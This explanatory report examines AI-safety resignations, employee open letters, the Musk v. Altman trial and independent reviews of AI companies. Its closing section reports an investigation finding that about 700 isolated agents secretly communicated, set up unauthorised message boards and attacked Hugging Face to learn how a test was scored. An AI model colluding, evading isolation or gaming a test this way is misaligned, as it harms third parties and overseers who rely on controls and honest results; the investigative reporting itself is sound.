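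A resignation matters most when it changes what the remaining staff do. If one researcher resigns in protest and the others carry on as before, the company loses only one researcher. But suppose an AI company has 200 researchers it would struggle to replace, and a decision makes each of them 5 percentage points more likely to leave. It can then expect to lose 10 more researchers (200 × 0.05), which may be enough to make the chief executive reconsider before anyone resigns.

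Resigning from an AI company doesn't remove the danger for a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone, so she has a reason to keep speaking out after she leaves, as far as her confidentiality agreement and any exit agreement allow.

### What Leike, Coxon and Robinson alleged

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained about its priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with its leaders for some time before reaching a "breaking point". OpenAI could confirm or refute his most specific charge, about his team's computing power, from its own records. Altman accepted that the company had more to do, but it dissolved the team almost immediately. Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That goes further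 than the evidence, because a company can break up a team and give its work to others. Later that month OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee, at first with Altman as a member, though nobody has shown that Leike's resignation prompted it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research on pretraining there and at OpenAI. His post on X had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the attention went to his claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That claim is about AI risk, and employees of a well-run company could believe it.

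He also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

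Two of Coxon's colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he also believed the company was "trying its best", so he agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not endorse the charge of irresponsibility. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, came closer to that charge, writing that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

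Anthropic does not seem to have officially responded to Coxon. Hubinger was giving his own opinion in the post that NDTV presented as Anthropic's response. As Wiblin recalls it, Amodei wrote the same month that AI systems' improvement of their own successors "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". This is consistent with Coxon's fears but doesn't address whether Anthropic was racing.

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He thought its leaders were too confident that they could fix problems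 as they arose, and that models this capable needed safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation.

According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. It also said it paused training or held back models when necessary. By then the company had paused training and held back models, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This fits Robinson's description of a company that repairs things after they break.

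Robinson is probably the best placed of the three to judge how OpenAI prepares its launches, since he oversaw the safety reports for so many of them. He was not a long-standing opponent of the company. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that about a month before he left, he posted that OpenAI was changing "significantly by the day" but that he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. His charge concerns culture, so it is harder to check than Leike's, which concerned a promised share of computing power. Coxon worked on training, so he could observe his colleagues' attitudes but may have known less about individual safety decisions.

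### A Right to Warn

Thirteen people, mostly current and former OpenAI staff, signed the June 2024 letter A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories wanted AI companies to commit to four principles, which the table compares with what companies had done by the end of November 2026.

| What the signatories asked companies to do | What companies have done |
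|---|---|
| Never forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity | OpenAI dropped its clause and its threat to equity in May 2024, before the letter. Anthropic said that July that it would not enforce its own clauses against people who raised safety concerns. |
| Let current and former staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Several companies offer an anonymous internal channel, but none clearly provides an independent recipient. |
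| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets | Some OpenAI and Anthropic staff criticise their employers online. OpenAI has published no clear rules on what they may discuss with outside experts. |
| Not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No major AI company appears to have agreed. OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. |

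OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The signatories deserve little credit for the end of its exit agreements, because Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the press reports that followed had already forced the company to act. Companies have made the least progress on the principle that would require them to give up the most control over their secrets.

Critics said the letter contained few specifics. Platformer noted that in the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman later described what seems to be the same event, a test in India that began before the joint safety board had approved it. A company's immediate denial is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a vague allegation,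 though readers in 2024 had little evidence by which to judge this one.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which warned that AI systems that do AI research could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control. The statement, as reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules for controlling the speed of such research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

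The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It had passed 1,300 by September. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

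This makes the letter weak evidence of dissent. Employees who signed it agreed with their chief executives and addressed their request to the US government. The companies' support may have made the letter more persuasive to the government, but it also shows how little the signatories asked of the companies. The signatories argued that no company could realistically slow down alone, which gave each company a reason to keep going until governments acted.

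The federal government does not appear to have given a direct public reply. Altman said he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote to the companies instead, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development among themselves until safety research caught up. The tools the signatories wanted do not yet exist, but Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining showed that one company could slow down for some weeks without them.

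*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that governments first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would change what the company works on without imposing a general halt.

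### Do scarce researchers steer policy?

Curi reported in October 2026 that a small group of elite researchers had become nearly as influential in the debate over AI regulation as Altman and Amodei. These researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce. A company that loses one may take a long time to find a replacement, and a rival may hire the person who left. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

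Her clearest example is that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

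OpenAI gives a different reason for its support. A spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology "ultimately drives our policy positions." The two explanations overlap because researchers tell executives what the technology can do. If a researcher reports that a model has escaped its test environment and then argues for outside audits, an executive who comes to support audits could credit either the finding or the argument.

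Executives also had their own reasons. Curi's sources told her that companies saw some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Public anger about AI was growing, and the midterm elections were weeks away. These pressures could explain the support for state bills fairly well, even if staff had no influence. They explain the cancelled donation less well, since researchers had criticised that particular group, but Brockman could also have wanted to avoid bad publicity before an election.

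Staff seem to have less influence when their demands would delay a company's models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though humans could see less of its reasoning, and later dismissed three of the employees who had pressed it hardest on that subject. But it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Researchers probably have some influence over both politics and releases, but the public evidence doesn't show that they can overrule a determined chief executive.

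Public pressure achieved less in the case of Anthropic's draft federal bill. After strong criticism, the company agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. According to Wiblin, the promised changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but would not give them the power critics cared about most, which was to halt the training of a model.

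Employees' bargaining power doesn't necessarily favour caution. They used it most effectively in November 2023, when the vast majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat credible, and the board gave in. Platformer pointed out that employees' shares would be worth millions if OpenAI continued as an ordinary start-up. Employees with that much equity can push management towards faster growth as easily as towards more safety.

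### Critics who are no longer in the room

OpenAI may have lost many of its most demanding employees, just as Hirschman's railway lost its most demanding customers. By August 2024, at least eight more researchers had left the company after Leike and Ilya Sutskever, including co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had decimated the staff who worked on the risks of human-level AI.

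OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, according to The Next Web. The timing doesn't prove that his resignation caused the closure, because a leader may resign after learning that the company plans to close the team. A team can also be closed without a resignation. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of "chief futurist".

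A resignation can matter even if the work continues. If the engineer who found nine days of unread logs resigned before the release meeting, the committee would have to judge how serious the gap was without the person who understood it best. Her replacement might know less, or might have taken the job because he worried less about safety.

Staying has drawbacks too. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring apparently stayed silent in public for months, and the company left the gap open. Coxon could say things under his own name that the employees who spoke anonymously to reporters in November 2026 could not safely say under theirs. His departure also prompted Hubinger and Marks to speak while they still had access and influence. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that similar earlier warnings had much less effect. The summer's breaches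 had made such warnings easier to believe, and support from current staff made Coxon's harder to dismiss as a grudge.

Leaving can also strengthen the competition that worries the people who leave. Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees who wanted a more careful company. The company they built had different rules, but it also added a competitor to the race that Coxon later described. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he resigned.

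### Signatories, sincerity and error

A list of signatories shows that many people hold a view, but not what proportion of their colleagues agree. Employees who thought Pacing the Frontier was foolish had no opposing letter to sign, and some signatories may have signed because their chief executive had. A launch-day copy of the list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Nearly a quarter withheld their names even though their leaders supported the statement. They may have feared their employers, or just wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

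Surveys are only a partial check on this selection, because people also choose whether to answer them. The research group AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan compares this with Hubinger's estimate, but Hubinger's estimate covered only the next decade and the survey question had no such limit, so his view is considerably more alarming.

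Some critics say AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. This accusation fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Giving up that money is good evidence that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

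Fist and colleagues examined the claims behind Pacing the Frontier. They found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much such automation would speed up AI development or whether it would cause severe risks. They were also unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm, since governments might regulate badly. They concluded that governments should prepare now in ways that have few downsides if the danger turns out to be small.

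A manager who gets a resignation letter can separate the claims she can check within a week from those she can't, such as a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030. She can find out how much computing power a team received, or how many days the testers had before the last launch, and correct any shortfall even if the person who resigned was wrong about everything else.

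## What can documents and sworn testimony prove?

A manager can check a departing researcher's complaint against the company's files. Outsiders usually see those files only if a lawsuit, a government inquiry or a share sale forces the company to produce them. Even then, a document may prove less than it seems to, and an honest witness may be repeating what someone else told her.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the fullest example so far. Musk, a co-founder and one of the company's main early funders, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose by turning it into a business. Altman's honesty became a central issue, so lawyers questioned the people who had removed him in 2023.

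### Which documents are most useful

The table ranks six kinds of document by how well they show what happened inside a company and who knew about it. The order would change for other questions. A policy, for example, is excellent evidence of what a company promised but poor evidence of what it did.

| Document | What it can show | Usual weakness | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test logs | What a system did, and when | Gaps, deletion, and nothing about people's reasons | Backups, or a second system that recorded the same events |
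| Messages written at the time | What one person told another before a dispute began | Somebody chose which messages to release | The whole conversation from the other person's copy |
| Board minutes | What directors formally received and decided | Brief, often edited by lawyers, with no trace of informal warnings | The papers for the meeting, and directors' own notes |
| Securities filings | What the company told investors, at legal risk | Broad warnings that fit almost any event | Internal reports from the same weeks |
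| Policies | What the company promised | No evidence that anyone kept the promise | The records of an actual case |
| Later memos that argue a case | What the author believed and could collect | One-sided and often second-hand | Interviews with the people they name |

Metadata, the information a computer stores about a file, can help with all of these. It can show that someone backdated a memo, but not that a memo was wrong when it was written.

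Suppose the engineer who found nine days of unread logs ends up in court. The monitor's records could prove that the gap existed, and her message to the team lead could prove that the lead knew. Neither would prove that a director knew. If the minutes record only that the board "received a safety update", she would need the briefing paper to show what the directors were told.

Messages can also mislead because people write for their reader. By several accounts, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, supplied much of the evidence against Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints about his management that she had earlier written, in September 2022, and apparently given him. Yet in the days after his dismissal, she texted him that things looked very bad and that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive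 could help reverse the dismissal. She was also the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. The texts and the letter alone would suggest that she had no part in his removal.

### Who can compel what

During discovery in a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests, including embarrassing ones. Lawyers can also subpoena people outside the case and question witnesses under oath before the trial. Each of these depositions normally lasts no more than seven hours.

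Anyone who defies a court order risks fines or jail for contempt. Lying under oath about something that matters to the case is perjury. It carries up to five years in prison under federal law, though prosecutors rarely bring charges over civil testimony. If a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case.

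These powers have limits, and several came up when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had written a second memo, about Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that nobody had produced it. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's team had known about the memo for some time and never asked for it. She also repeatedly told Sutskever not to answer questions, sometimes because the answer would reveal confidential conversations with his lawyers.

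One question she blocked was how much his stake in OpenAI was worth. At the trial he put it at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The figure helps in judging his testimony, because a stake that large gives him little reason to damage OpenAI's reputation. But he now runs a competing AI company, as does Murati.

The threat of prison discourages witnesses from lying, but they can still forget. Sutskever could not remember exactly which director had asked for his memo about Altman, or whether Murati had seen the final version. Two honest witnesses can also disagree because they use a word differently. Sutskever called it lying when Altman told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Someone else might have called it indecision, or an attempt to keep both men happy.

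The public sees only part of what the lawyers collect. Thousands of pages became public before the trial, the newsletter Sources reported, but they included only parts of the main depositions. The published copy of Sutskever's deposition skips from page 169 to page 300. The US District Court for the Northern District of California offered live audio from 4 May, so people could listen to much of the trial (*Musk v. Altman trial*, 2026).

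### What the jurors could not hear

Much of what the public knew about Altman's dismissal never reached the jury as evidence. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded a Wall Street Journal article about the dismissal as hearsay, meaning a statement from outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof that it is true. Nobody can cross-examine the person who made such a statement. Musk's lawyers could not avoid the exclusion by having a former director read the article aloud in her deposition.

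The judge also excluded social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The date and description match Jan Leike's complaint that safety had come second to products. But she allowed questions to former director Helen Toner about an article Toner had co-written, because Toner could testify about her own words.

Her rulings also barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors that a prominent law firm had independently investigated Altman's dismissal, or that two state attorneys general had not objected to the company's restructuring. The excluded material is not necessarily false, and outsiders can still use it as long as they remember that nobody has tested it as a court would.

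### Sutskever's memo, claim by claim

In his 52-page memo of 2023, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against each other. By his account, the independent directors had asked him for the memo after earlier discussions, and he thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent it only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. The memo survived and became an exhibit in the lawsuit.

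Most or all of Sutskever's screenshots came from Murati. The table lists the memo's main claims that appear in the released testimony and his basis for each.

| What Sutskever wrote about Altman | How Sutskever knew | Who could speak from first-hand knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| He misled Murati about the legal view on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati told him | Murati, Altman and the lawyer Jason Kwon |
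| He lost his job running the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour | Murati told him what another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | People who ran Y Combinator |
| He set Murati and Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against each other | Murati told him | Murati, Amodei and Altman |
| He subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Murati, Altman and Diane Yoon, who attended some of their meetings |
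| He told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things | His own dealings with Altman, at least in part | Sutskever, Pachocki and Altman |
| He would neither accept nor reject Dario Amodei's demands to run all research and have Brockman fired | Partly unclear; Sutskever said he did not know the demands precisely | Altman and Amodei |

Sutskever did not check the relevant claims with Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon. He said this had not occurred to him because he fully believed Murati. The claim that Y Combinator fired Altman is the weakest, since it had passed through at least two people before Sutskever wrote it down. Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham has publicly denied it.

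The claim that matters most for safety is about GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the board, Sutskever said he didn't know. He also didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, though in 2023 he had thought he did. He said no new facts had changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

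Mira Murati said under oath that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need to send a new model to the board, and that this was untrue (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had asked Kwon, and his account did not match Altman's, so she made sure the model went through the board to be safe.

Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, because she does not appear to have heard Kwon give Altman his opinion, and Altman could have misunderstood it. An email from Kwon to Altman, written before Altman spoke to Murati, would be better evidence. Sutskever's memo adds little on this point because his information came from her.

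Musk's lawyers described the episode differently. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations, how a board should view this conduct. Schizer replied that a board could not accept it, but he was assuming that Molo's account was true. If Murati was describing the same model, her testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that the model was released without a review.

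The directors could have resolved some of this in 2023. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that they speak to several people, including two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether they had. He thought they had rushed because they were inexperienced, and described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and Murati testified by recorded deposition. She said she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her. She called her criticism "completely management related". But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A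 person can consistently think that a chief executive misleads people and that the company would fall apart without him.

Another former director, Shivon Zilis, gave some support to Toner's public claim that the directors had no warning of ChatGPT's release. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to help his case. Toner doesn't share those loyalties, which makes their agreement more convincing than either account alone.

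Toner and Murati remembered the same events differently. Toner testified that concerns raised by Murati and Sutskever had added significantly to the board's own. She complained that Murati then became "remarkably passive" and showed no interest in telling her own staff about her part in the decision. Murati emphasised the danger to the company. Both had reputations to protect, since Toner had backed a dismissal that failed and Murati had supported both sides.

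Sutskever testified in person on 11 May and repeated his main accusation. Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. In his deposition, he had said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that he collected screenshots after the independent directors asked for them. Only the trial transcript could show whether the difference comes from his testimony or from the reporter's summary.

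Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said there had been misunderstandings with the board but that he had not tried to deceive it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that he repeatedly said he had not seen the testimony of Murati and other former colleagues when asked about their statements. His denial that he meant to mislead the board does not settle whether what he told Murati about the safety review was accurate.

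OpenAI's main answer was that Musk, who owns xAI, wanted to hurt a competitor. That is a good reason to examine his case closely, but it does less to discredit Murati and Sutskever, who had no obvious interest in helping him. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no single document that settled the matter. The judge said the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

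### How the case ended

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they didn't have to say whom they believed about Altman's management. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding, which concerned only timing.

Musk's three claims had cut-off dates of August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The argument over GPT-4 Turbo came after all three dates, so the jurors could reach their verdict without considering it. They answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The court therefore never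 decided whether Altman lied to colleagues or directors, or whether OpenAI broke its charitable promises.

Both sides claimed more than the court had decided. In January, Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the case should go to trial, citing "considerable evidence raising a triable issue" about what Microsoft knew. The ruling meant only that a reasonable jury might side with Musk. One of Musk's lawyers said it confirmed there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given false assurances, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. After the trial, OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported. The jurors had made no finding about Musk's motives.

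According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), Musk said he would appeal, and a separate competition-law part of the case was still unresolved in May. If an appeals court rules that he sued in time, another trial could decide the questions this one did not.

Even a full verdict would have revealed little about how OpenAI tests its models. The judge did not want the trial to become a debate about the dangers of AI, and the AI expert Stuart Russell offered no opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach could reveal more, because the state could ask for the emails in which two employees reportedly warned about missing monitors. Devin Kim's suit could produce similar evidence about xAI. If the companies settle, though, most of the documents may stay private.

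### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

A company can answer a letter from members of Congress partly, late or not at all. A false reply may not be a crime, because the federal law against false statements covers investigations by congressional committees but probably not letters from members writing on their own, such as the House Democrats' letter about OpenAI's dismissed researchers. Such letters are still useful because they put precise questions on the public record. If OpenAI tells Congress that it answered a warning on a certain date, its employees will know whether that is true.

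Congressional committees can issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath at a hearing. If a company ignores a subpoena, the full chamber can vote to hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. Hearings are a poor way to establish details because each member usually gets about five minutes, and a well-prepared executive can spend most of that on one answer. In a deposition, one lawyer has hours to ask the same witness who told him something, when, and whether he checked it.

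The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger powers than a member of Congress writing a letter. It can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony without suing anyone, and it can ask a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. An official confirmed in September 2026 that the commission was conducting an inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

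The FTC could, for example, compare a company's logs with its public promise to monitor dangerous tests. But rules about deception would be harder to apply to a reckless test that contradicted no promise. The public might also learn little, because the FTC keeps most of what it collects confidential and can close an inquiry without explaining what it found. The inquiry itself is not evidence that any of the companies broke the law.

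### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's November share sale produced another kind of evidence, the registration statement that a company files before a public offering to describe its business, management and risks. Reporters learned from Anthropic's filing the limits of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the chief executive. Details like these help investors work out who could overrule a safety decision, but they don't show whether anyone has done so.

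If Anthropic's registration statement got an important fact wrong, or misled investors by leaving one out, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they can show that they checked it carefully. Deliberately making false statements in it is a crime. To sue over statements in most later reports, investors generally have to prove that the company knew they were false or was reckless.

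Buyers who sue over the registration statement also have to show that their shares came from the offering. People who bought on the exchange may find that difficult, because employees could sell their own shares there too.

A statement such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate" is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. In the court's example, a company that says it believes it is obeying the law doesn't have to mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues disagree with him. By the same reasoning, a listed AI company could probably call its safeguards adequate without disclosing one engineer's objection. That claim would be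 easier to challenge if the company's safety committee had advised against a release and the chief executive had overruled the committee.

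## What can an independent review establish?

A company can open its files to outsiders without waiting for a lawsuit. It might hire a law firm after a crisis, ask researchers to reconstruct an accident, or give them desks and laptops for several months. These reviewers usually see more than a journalist does and finish sooner than a court. But they can't force anyone to answer, and they normally work on terms the company has agreed to. Five of those terms largely decide what a review is worth:

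1. Who chose the reviewers, and who paid them
2. Which questions they had to answer
3. Which people and records they could reach
4. Who controlled what they published
5. What anyone had to do about the findings

A review can do well on four of these and still leave an important question unexamined. Suppose a company hires excellent reviewers to find out what its model did during the nine days when nobody read the engineer's test logs. They read every log and correctly report that the model never left its practice network. Nobody asked them why the status report had left out the unread logs, so their review doesn't cover it. The company can then truthfully announce that an independent review found no breach.

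### WilmerHale and the dismissal of Sam Altman

After Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, the new board commissioned a review of his dismissal. OpenAI (2023) announced that two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, would oversee the review and had chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale after interviewing several law firms. WilmerHale was working for the board, so OpenAI presumably paid for the review.

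Taylor and Summers had taken no part in the events under review, which was a good reason to put them in charge. But they had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. A report concluding that he should not have returned would have caused a second crisis at their company.

According to OpenAI, the lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The review took about three months and ended in March 2024. Unlike lawyers in a court case, they could not compel witnesses to talk.

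OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI released a summary but not the report itself. According to the same article, the old directors acted in good faith but did not foresee that dismissing Altman would destabilise the company. Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) adds that they dismissed him without letting him address their concerns.

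Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reports two other conclusions, that the old board had acted within its discretion and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These are compatible, because directors can be free to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. But neither conclusion establishes whether Altman gave the directors accurate information. Taylor spoke of a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman and Greg Brockman, but that doesn't establish whether the directors had good reason to distrust them.

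Outsiders don't know whether WilmerHale examined the claim that Altman misdescribed safety approvals to the board, or whom it believed, though the full report may well cover both. OpenAI had some reason to withhold the report, since witnesses may have spoken in confidence and publication could have weakened the company's legal privilege in later lawsuits. But it could have published the list of questions and a finding on each without naming witnesses.

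Acting on the review, the new board immediately declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board. The review is therefore good evidence of what the new directors concluded after lawyers had looked at a great deal of material, but poor evidence about any particular disputed statement. For example, the public learned more about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo from Mira Murati's testimony in the Musk trial than from WilmerHale's dozens of interviews.

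### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The inquiry into the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face produced a much fuller public record, though hardly any of it concerns OpenAI's management. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis and valued that use at roughly $400,000.

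METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI asked for the last question.

METR's investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a larger set, chosen by a simpler rule. METR substantially revised its report as a result, and praised OpenAI's willingness to share. The report would have been considerably worse if the inquiry had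 ended after the two days first planned.

The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it checked for missing records by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find, in its transcripts, the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

A check like this can catch a large omission. If a company had left out the agents behind 20% of the messages, a sample of 100 messages would have less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing five or fewer that couldn't be traced. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not reveal an exchange that was missing from both.

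METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which led them to look for ways to cheat. This finding about the test is useful to whoever designs the next one.

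METR made no findings on how OpenAI handled the breach. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour during training and everything after 13 July. The investigators therefore could not say whether staff should have stopped the test after the June alert, or whether executives had dismissed earlier warnings about monitoring.

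METR came closest in a footnote, where it reported that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This fits OpenAI's account of what a team noticed that month, but the footnote does not record when the researchers learned of this tendency or whom they told.

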